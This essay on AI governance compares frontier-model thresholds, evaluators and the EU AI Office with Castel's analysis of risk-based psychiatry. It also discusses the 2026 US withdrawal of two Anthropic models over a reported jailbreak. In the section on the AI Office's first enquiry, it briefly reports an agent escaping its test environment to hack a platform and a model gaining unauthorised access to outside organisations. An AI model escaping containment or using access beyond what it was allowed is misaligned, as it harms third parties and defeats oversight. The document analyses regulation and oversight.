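External tests of a particular system can also be limited in scope. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 for ten working days before its release to study whether the model could speed up AI research. It did not try to verify Anthropic's thresholds or establish whether the model was aligned.

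### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two particular AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. President Trump had just issued an executive order on AI that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department placed the models under export controls, which required foreign nationals to get US approval to use them (Bloomberg Government, *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Tech Policy Press, *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*).

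The stated reason concerned Fable 5 specifically. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak the model, which means getting round its safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market, and that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

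About two weeks later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Lawyers questioned whether export law allowed any of this. Lawfare called it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review thought the law did not fit the case well, partly because the department had said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it, and because a model's future answers do not exist yet.

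Critics of different political leanings also objected to the procedure. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argued that the government had imposed the preclearance its own order disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary scheme. The left-leaning Center for American Progress saw de facto licensing emerging, and an October analysis in Lawfare reached much the same conclusion.

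Some suspected that the June order was a reprisal. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The timing does not prove that the order was a reprisal, but without published criteria the government could do little to rebut the suspicion.

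Examiners could have found out whether the withdrawal was needless without anyone having to come to harm. Confinement hid a psychiatrist's mistakes, but examiners can still test a withdrawn model. They could have tried the reported jailbreak on Fable 5 to see whether it worked and what it made possible, then tried similar methods on rival models. If the rival models gave the same help, Anthropic's objection would have been largely right, and withdrawing only its models would have achieved little.

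However, it would have required access to the method and the model, which most outsiders did not have. The sentence from Lutnick's letter does not show whether the order was justified either. The order might have been justified if Anthropic added safeguards after 12 June, but probably was not if the same safeguards had been there all along. The absence of known serious misuse after the models returned is also weak evidence, because such misuse was unlikely in any given week and better safeguards may have prevented it.

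Customers saw immediately what they had lost through the withdrawal and could say so publicly, which few asylum patients could do. Testing could also have shown whether the weakness was real and unique to Anthropic, but not whether someone would have used it to do serious harm during those 19 days.

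## Who decides once assessment is separated from action?

The order that forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use in June 2026 came from the US Commerce Department, not from professional testers of AI models. Castel expected this kind of division between assessing and deciding. He thought that managing people by risk factors would lead psychiatrists and social workers to assess people they no longer treated, and to lose their influence over policy to the administrators who used their assessments.

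### Castel's two consequences

Psychiatrists traditionally aimed to take complete charge of their patients, first in the asylum and later in the sector. Castel counts even psychoanalysis in this tradition, since an analyst sees the same client for years. By the early 1980s, however, administrators increasingly wanted only the specialist's opinion, which they used to decide where the person should go.

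Castel's main example is the disability law of 1975. According to a note in his essay, technical committees with a majority of specialists prepared each file, but commissions made up mostly of representatives from administrative agencies made the decisions. Castel writes that most practitioners were turning against the law because they saw it as a fatal threat to their professions.

The second consequence, Castel thought, was that computers were ending doctors' ability to bargain with officials. Doctors had always complained that officials refused them money and imposed petty rules, but doctors could also charm an official, get round a regulation or intimidate a manager. The two sides were nearly equal, so they could bargain. Now practitioners supplied information that officials stored, combined and passed on through their own channels, and the manager, in his words, "holds all the cards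 and controls the game".

### How doctors and officials used to make policy

Castel based his picture of the earlier bargaining on four phases, which he found in both France and the United States. Practitioners first work out a new arrangement by trial and error to deal with a problem they face every day. They then ask the authorities to adopt it, as the alienist Esquirol did in his 1819 report to the interior minister on hospitals for the insane. Years or even decades of compromise follow, and finally the government makes the arrangement official. The law of 1838, the circular of 1960 and the American act of 1963 all came about this way.

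In the last phase the professionals feel betrayed. They accuse officials of withholding resources and turning a humane idea into bureaucracy or repression. Castel has limited sympathy for them. He says a law can serve its main purpose, giving officials a coherent way to manage an awkward problem, even if nobody applies it to the letter, and that the professionals forget how much of the system they supplied themselves.

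Castel did not regard psychiatrists as mere agents of the state, and he cited Italy as proof. Reformist psychiatrists there used their official powers to undermine the asylum from inside. In 1978 they won a law that provided for closing the existing psychiatric hospitals and moved acute cases to small units in general hospitals.

AI testing has passed through the first three phases quickly. Hospital practice had been changing for more than thirty years before the law of 1838, whereas the first company safety frameworks appeared in 2023 and lawmakers in California and the EU had built on them by 2025. According to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, experts also took part in the official stage, when the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the nine-month drafting of that part of the Code of Practice. Some disillusion came early too. Jan Leike,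 who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to products.

Unlike Castel's psychiatrists, who complained about the ministry, Leike was complaining about his employer. Many of the people who devised the first tests and thresholds worked for companies that the later rules would cover, so when they offered their methods to officials, they were also helping to write the rules for their own employers. Despite this difference, AI policy so far looks more like the bargaining Castel thought was ending than like the system he expected to replace it.

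### From a test to a decision

The bargaining is over general rules, but decisions about particular models are made differently. For example, when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it could tell Anthropic what it found, but only Anthropic could hold the model back.

Inside a company, the people who run the tests usually do not make the final decision either. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a report on a new model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether the model had reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework of the same year, a group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Both resemble the arrangement under the disability law, in which specialists prepared the file and a commission decided. But the line between expert and manager is less clear in an AI company. Anthropic's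 designated officer, Jared Kaplan, was a physicist and the company's chief scientist.

Companies that signed the Code must submit a report on a model to the AI Office in Brussels before releasing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among what the report should cover. If the AI Office is not satisfied, it can demand more documents. It can then test the model itself under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, after consulting a board of the member states' representatives.

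The AI Office is part of the Commission, but the Act gives the two different tasks. The Office evaluates models, and under *Article 93* the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers to demand documents, evaluate and request measures as escalating steps, but Article 93 is worded more loosely. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises concern before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model.

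The European Commission can also act before it opens a formal case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to keep a model off the market if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. An official could therefore stop a model that no government tester had examined. This may be right in an emergency, but it means that officials can sometimes act without an assessment, whereas in Castel's account they still needed one.

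### What four kinds of assessor can do

A company's own safety team, METR, AISI and the EU's AI Office have very different powers.

| | Access to the model | Right to publish | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Usually the fullest, including unfinished versions | What the company approves | Can improve the model and its safeguards, but executives decide on release |
| METR | What the developer agrees to | Its own reports, within the terms of its agreements | None |
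| UK AISI | What the developer agrees to, sometimes before release | Its own research, without sensitive details | None over release |
| EU AI Office | Can demand as much as the company's employees have | Limited by business secrecy | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine its provider |

METR and AISI rely on developers' cooperation. AISI stated in 2024 that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Both can embarrass a company by publishing their findings, but their freedom to publish depends on the terms they accept. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and said that this was not true of its other published reports.

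The AI Office's access is much stronger on paper. It can ask for the source code, the model's parameters and the computers that run the model, and it can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did. But outside experts who run these tests must keep the provider's secrets. According to the European Commission, the 60 members of the Act's scientific panel have also signed confidentiality declarations. An evaluator working for the Office may therefore see more than METR does but be allowed to disclose less.

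The Commission must also consider whether an expert is independent of the provider, taking into account any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but it could count against evaluators who gained their experience by testing models for developers.

### Who holds the information?

Castel's managers were powerful because they controlled the data, whereas the EU's officials have legal power but few staff to use it. In June Agence Europe counted just over 40 people working on AI safety, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. That is slightly more than Stan's figure of 36 for the evaluation unit, but the two may have counted different things. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

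Their first big enquiry shows how much they depend on the companies. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

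Lawyers doubt that the Office can go much further in this case, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. But a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It would be hard for the Commission to judge whether a recall is necessary, because the company has the model, the logs and most of the people who understand them. For now, the manager in control is more likely to be a company executive than a civil servant.

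The US government has kept secret its rules for reviewing advanced AI models before release, a voluntary framework it finished around the beginning of August 2026. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

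Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, including the seven-page framework itself. Protect Democracy had also asked which "trusted partners" take part and what legal authority the framework rests on.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test plan could help someone evade the tests, and participating companies presumably know their terms. But it is hard to see why the legal basis should be secret too. Without the documents, outsiders cannot find out whether the government's testers can delay a model, only advise someone who can, or do neither. An evaluator who objected to how a test result was used would not know which rule to challenge.

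### When the same company tests and repairs

Castel's separation of diagnosis from treatment fits METR and AISI well, because they examine models that other people train. It fits developers badly, because they do most of the testing and also act on the results. When Anthropic's tests suggested that Mythos 5 might help attackers, Anthropic itself blocked more biology requests. Its staff can find a fault, retrain the model and test it again, which resembles the continuity of care that Castel thought psychiatry was losing.

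Regulators are trying to introduce some separation. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's eighth commitment. Under that commitment, a company must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- oversight of how the company manages the risk, for example by a committee of the board
- ownership, which means managing the risk, normally by the executives who run research or products
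- support and monitoring, by an executive who does not run those activities
- assurance, meaning a check that the arrangements are adequate, for example by internal auditors

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage a balanced attitude to risk. The analysis focuses on the four responsibilities because, more than a year after the Code appeared, they most needed clarification. It compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist.

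The Code deliberately creates some of the distance that Castel regretted. A head of product who also judged the product's safety would have an obvious reason to find it safe. Psychiatric patients lost something when the person who assessed them no longer knew or treated them. But a model does not need a trusted doctor, and independence matters more here than a close relationship.

Separating assessment from action still has a drawback, because treating a problem can be a way to learn about it. For example, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in tests. A developer could investigate by training two versions of a model, one with the latest alignment training and one without, and comparing them. An outside evaluator usually can't do this and has to judge the training by its results.

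### The training delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run fits poorly with any account in which thresholds and files determine everything. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment work.

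*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He cited no test result or capability threshold in that explanation. Anthropic had judged its own readiness and decided that it should do better. The people who made that judgement could also move staff to fix the problem, so the same people controlled both assessment and treatment.

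This counts against Castel's first claim but hardly against his second. Safety staff may well have pressed for the delay, but the company's leaders had the power to order it or refuse it, and they can end it when they choose. A voluntary delay shows that executives sometimes act on safety concerns when no rule obliges them to, but it gives the people who raise those concerns no right to stop the next run.

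### Can evaluators refuse?

Castel attributed France's lead in computerised screening to its centralised state, which could easily carry out a national plan. GAMIN was harder to carry out than this suggests, because social workers refused to fill in its sheets and several councils refused to pay for it. The system needed the social workers' replies, which gave them power, so "total subordination" was an exaggeration even in Castel's own example.

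AI evaluators have less of this kind of power. If METR declined to test a model, its developer could still release it. The Code generally requires companies to have outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models, but it excuses a company that searched early enough and could not find anyone suitable. A boycott by all qualified evaluators might therefore delay a release slightly without preventing it. A developer's employees are better placed to obstruct, because they are harder to replace and can report violations to the AI Office through a secure channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

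Evaluators do have influence because their skills are scarce. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office had trouble filling senior posts but recruited safety staff from Oxford, Google and AISI. So some of the administrators are former practitioners who can argue with a company's scientists as equals. The European Commission is also consulting evaluators about how qualified and independent they should have to be. The scientific panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and it held a special meeting in October about models escaping control.

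Castel's claim about subordination applies to AI better than his claim about separation, if "total" is dropped. Diagnosis and treatment have separated only for outside evaluators, and partly for good reasons. Subordination is more general, because METR, AISI and a developer's own testers all hand their findings to someone else who decides. These testers have considerable influence over the thresholds, much as Castel's psychiatrists once had over mental health policy. But unlike an asylum doctor, who could also decide whether to let a particular patient go home, hardly anyone who tests AI models for a living can decide whether a particular model is released.

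## What does the resemblance prove about AI regulation?

A critic of AI thresholds could turn the parallels so far into a short argument:

1. Castel showed that governing by risk factors has serious costs.
2. AI thresholds are a way of governing by risk factors.
3. AI thresholds therefore have those costs.

The second premise is roughly true of compute thresholds, at least until the provider notifies the Commission. The first needs more caution, because Castel described these harms but did not measure them, and the people harmed were infants, mothers, patients and disabled adults. The conclusion follows only if the method itself causes the harms. Some of them may arise because the files described human beings, and those could disappear when the file describes a computer program.

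### Which costs carry over

Social workers feared that labelling a small child would help cause the predicted trouble. Teachers might expect less of the child, and the child might come to agree with them. This worry doesn't apply to an AI model, which has no childhood for a label to affect. (Some philosophers think AI systems could have interests, but the argument against thresholds does not rely on this.) The model's maker could lose customers who don't want a product officially listed as a systemic risk. But being listed also marks the model as one of the most advanced in the world, which might help sales.

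GAMIN also stored private facts about mothers, such as their illnesses, whereas a compute figure reveals at worst a trade secret. Privacy becomes a problem later, when a company's safeguards include software that checks customers' requests for signs of misuse. The software screens a whole population, most of whom have done nothing wrong, so it is closer to predetection than anything the Commission does with a FLOP count. It still differs from GAMIN because it responds to something the customer wrote.

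The American order of June 2026 came even closer, because it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by users' nationality, and the mother's nationality was among the facts that Castel listed for GAMIN. The order was a rule about a product, but it sorted the product's users by a characteristic that was no evidence of what any of them intended to do.

AI companies have a right to a hearing under the EU's rule, but their customers have no part in the procedure. A hospital that has built a service on a model must rely on the provider to argue the case.

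Of Castel's complaints, the one that applies best to AI regulation is that risk supplies endless reasons to intervene. In finance, systemic risk usually means the danger that one failure will bring down the whole system. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) shows that the AI Act's version is much broader, since it also covers harm that arises when models interact with society. Carey cites a taxonomy of these risks with thirteen main entries and fifty contributing factors. However, a long list of risks does not by itself bring more models under the rule, but mostly gives the same few companies more to assess.

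Castel's charge that planners ignore the harm done by prevention is less fair to the defenders of compute thresholds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, but that rules to stop a release would need a careful analysis of costs and benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) opposes using compute to settle high-stakes decisions directly. Heim and Koessler would let a company relax precautionary security measures once it had shown that its model did not need them. These positions all consider the burdens of prevention, although *Pitfalls* calls the downside of registration negligible without measuring it. The EU's duties are much heavier than registration and much lighter than a ban, so judgements about those two do not settle whether the duties' benefits justify their burdens.

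### Persons and products

It can be unjust to treat a mother with suspicion when she shows no symptoms, because people who have done nothing wrong have a right to live undisturbed. A state that interferes with them owes them a reason that concerns them in particular. Nobody owes a product such a reason, so it can be ordinary prudence to suspect an aircraft before it shows any fault. Aviation authorities examine every new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate that it is safe.

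The cost of a mistake differs too. Suppose that the extra tests and security for a model cost $5 million and would avert half of the disasters that such models would otherwise cause. Take a disaster costing $1 billion, about the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under California's law. If p is the probability that the model would cause one, the precautions are worth their cost when

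p × 0.5 × $1,000 million > $5 million, which is the same as p > 1 per cent.

A 1 per cent chance of violence would never justify locking a man up for years, but it could justify testing a model for a few months. The record so far is too short to show whether the real figure is above or below 1 per cent.

Mistakes about products still harm people. If a regulator holds back a harmless model, its developer's staff and investors lose money and its users go without something useful. If the regulator allows a dangerous one, the victims may be people who have never used it. These are good reasons to want an accurate rule, but they apply to any product regulation and don't give the model a claim to individual treatment.

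The AI Act distinguishes between scoring people and classifying products. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the uses of AI that the Act bans, which include assessing from a profile the risk that an individual will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts. The Act also puts AI used in schools, employment, essential public services, policing and border control into a high-risk category with its own duties. Castel's worries apply directly to software that scores people in this way. A critic who wants to use his essay against AI would find such software a better target than the compute threshold, though the Act's rules on it already reflect some of the same worries.

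### Resemblance, descent and error

AI rules could resemble GAMIN without descending from the same tradition, and they could descend from it without being mistaken. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

AI regulation can resemble the practices Castel described without being a mistake. Many countries test the blood of newborn babies for phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disease. Like GAMIN, the test covers every infant and comes before any symptom. Few people object, because the test is accurate and a special diet prevents severe brain damage. GAMIN's designers could not point to comparable accuracy or benefits, which was a much more serious fault than its use of a computerised list.

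Descent does not establish one either. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, but that doesn't make a correlation coefficient any less valid. But if officials adopted a rule mainly because it saved them work, its adoption is poor evidence that it protects anyone. Fry says that risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers believed that too many rules were burdening industry and wanted to concentrate scarce resources where they were most needed. This history is a reason to check whether a particular rule works.

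To prove a threshold mistaken, a critic has to show that it misses its aim, costs too much or wrongs someone. Carey does this by arguing that a model below 10^25 FLOP could still pose a systemic risk if built into critical infrastructure, while a larger model might pose none. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies redesign their products around legal categories, so compliance improves while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz presents this as a general feature of complex systems and doesn't measure how often it happens, whereas DeepSeek's R1 is an actual example of a capable model below the threshold. Critics can make all of these objections without referring to Castel.

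### A threshold in tonnes

The claim about descent also has a strong rival in industrial safety law. In July 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, spread dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European Community adopted its first directive on major industrial accidents in 1982. The European Union's current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), divides sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantities of dangerous substances they hold.

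For the most acutely toxic category, the European Union sets the lower tier at 5 tonnes and the upper tier at 20. For the next category, the figures are 50 and 200. A site may hold several substances without reaching the limit for any of them. In that case the operator divides each quantity by its limit and adds up the results. A plant with 12 tonnes from the first category and 100 tonnes from the second would have an upper-tier total of

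12/20 + 100/200 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The total is above 1, so the plant belongs to the upper tier, although neither quantity alone would have put it there. Castel would have recognised this as a combination of abstract factors. An official can calculate the total without visiting the plant, and it is the same whether the plant is well or badly run.

Under the European Union directive, operators must notify the authorities and draw up a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report and emergency plans. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has set a different programme after assessing the sites' hazards. The law therefore moves from a numerical threshold to notification and then to examination, as the AI Act does, without any contribution from psychiatry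 or social work.

Some features that made the AI rule look like GAMIN or the asylum seem ordinary in the regulation of chemical plants. The operator of a new plant has to notify the authorities before the plant is built or starts operating. Excellent valves do not take a plant out of the upper tier, just as good safeguards do not free a model from its classification. Yet nobody would compare the plant with an asylum patient. The directive also has a rough counterpart to the AI provider's right to contest the presumption. The Commission can assess whether a particular substance could cause a major accident, although a favourable result would help every site that holds the substance.

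Quantity limits of this kind are older than GAMIN. Under Britain's Explosives Act of 1875, a shopkeeper could keep a little gunpowder on registered premises, but anyone who wanted to store more needed a licence. Such limits also apply to things other than explosives and poisons. Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks.

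None of this proves that the AI Act's compute threshold came from chemical regulation. The Act as a whole owes a great deal to product law. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe it as a combination of two traditions, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) finds "the idiom of product safety" in the duties of providers of high-risk systems, who must reduce risks to an acceptable level. But legislators added the rules for systemic-risk models late, after the release of ChatGPT. They took the term "systemic risk" from finance and platform regulation, and Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* notes that their description of it uses the vocabulary of AI safety but has unclear origins. The threshold probably came from more than one source.

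A follower of Foucault could reply that chemical regulation and GAMIN belong to the same category, since both make dangers to a population calculable so that officials can manage them. Castel himself listed pollution among modern risks. The reply may well be right, but the category would then also include rules on gunpowder stores and meat inspection, so belonging to it would no longer be an objection to a rule.

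The comparison with chemical regulation can also make AI thresholds look better justified than they are. Twenty tonnes of poison are still on the site when the inspector arrives, chemists know how toxic they are, and engineers can estimate how far a cloud would spread. With AI, the developer has already used the compute, and nobody knows how much harm goes with a given number of FLOP. Whether a rule comes from a respectable or a disreputable earlier one doesn't settle whether it is justified.

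### What a genealogy can show

Scholars have already critically examined the idea of risk in the AI Act, but without using Castel. Galan and Schmidt's *Risky Applications* comes closest to his method. It offers a genealogy of risk in the Commission's 2021 proposal, tracing how such terms came to have their present significance and effects. The abstract, which does not mention Castel, emphasises the private bodies that write technical standards and finds continuity with the EU's product safety law.

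Isabel Kusche's sociological analysis of the Act (2024), on which Carey draws, uses the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A possible harm is a risk for those whose decision may cause it and a danger for everyone else who may suffer it. A company that releases a model takes a risk, while the public faces a danger, however carefully the company has tested the model. This distinction differs from Castel's and is arguably more useful for AI, because it directs attention to people who have no part in the decision. Kusche also looked for a principle behind the Act's list of high-risk uses and concluded that the list came from political judgements. The Commission may add uses whose risk is equivalent to that of uses already listed, but the Act gives no method for deciding what is equivalent.

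Fry relies mainly on scholars of regulation such as Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, and argues that the Act's categories hide decisions about whose interests count. Fry gives the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that mostly returns pictures of Black women. Such results may affect people's careers, yet the Act does not classify a search engine as high-risk for producing them. Fry adds that some harms from frontier models are too uncertain to count as risks, because nobody can calculate their probability. That is a fair objection to the word "risk", but legislators can have good reason to guard against a danger whose probability they cannot calculate.

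Genealogy is good at finding the choices inside rules that look technical, and these studies do the same. The thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for a model and 20 tonnes for a chemical plant don't mark any change in the model or the plant. Heim and Koessler say that policymakers have to decide which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which measurement picks out those models, where to set the threshold and what to require above it. Measurements can help with the middle three decisions, but the first and last depend on what people most want to avoid and what they will give up to avoid it. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, find similar value judgements in setting acceptable levels of risk, balancing conflicting values and writing standards. They call for further political debate so that these choices do not lack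 democratic legitimacy.

A genealogy can also trace who gains authority when people treat such choices as technical. Carey points out that the Act left much of the meaning of systemic risk to the Code of Practice, which AI companies helped to draft along with academics and civil society groups. Carey expects companies to favour risks they can measure. The Code's third draft moved risks to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and the final Code does not include them among the four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must examine.

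Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials who interpret these rules in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to humanity's long-term future. Its concern with catastrophe competes with an older tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights. Citizens have good reason to want to know about these links, because such officials may devote more of a small staff's time to engineered viruses than to discrimination. But the links do not show that the officials have ranked the dangers wrongly. A critic would have to compare the dangers themselves to show that.
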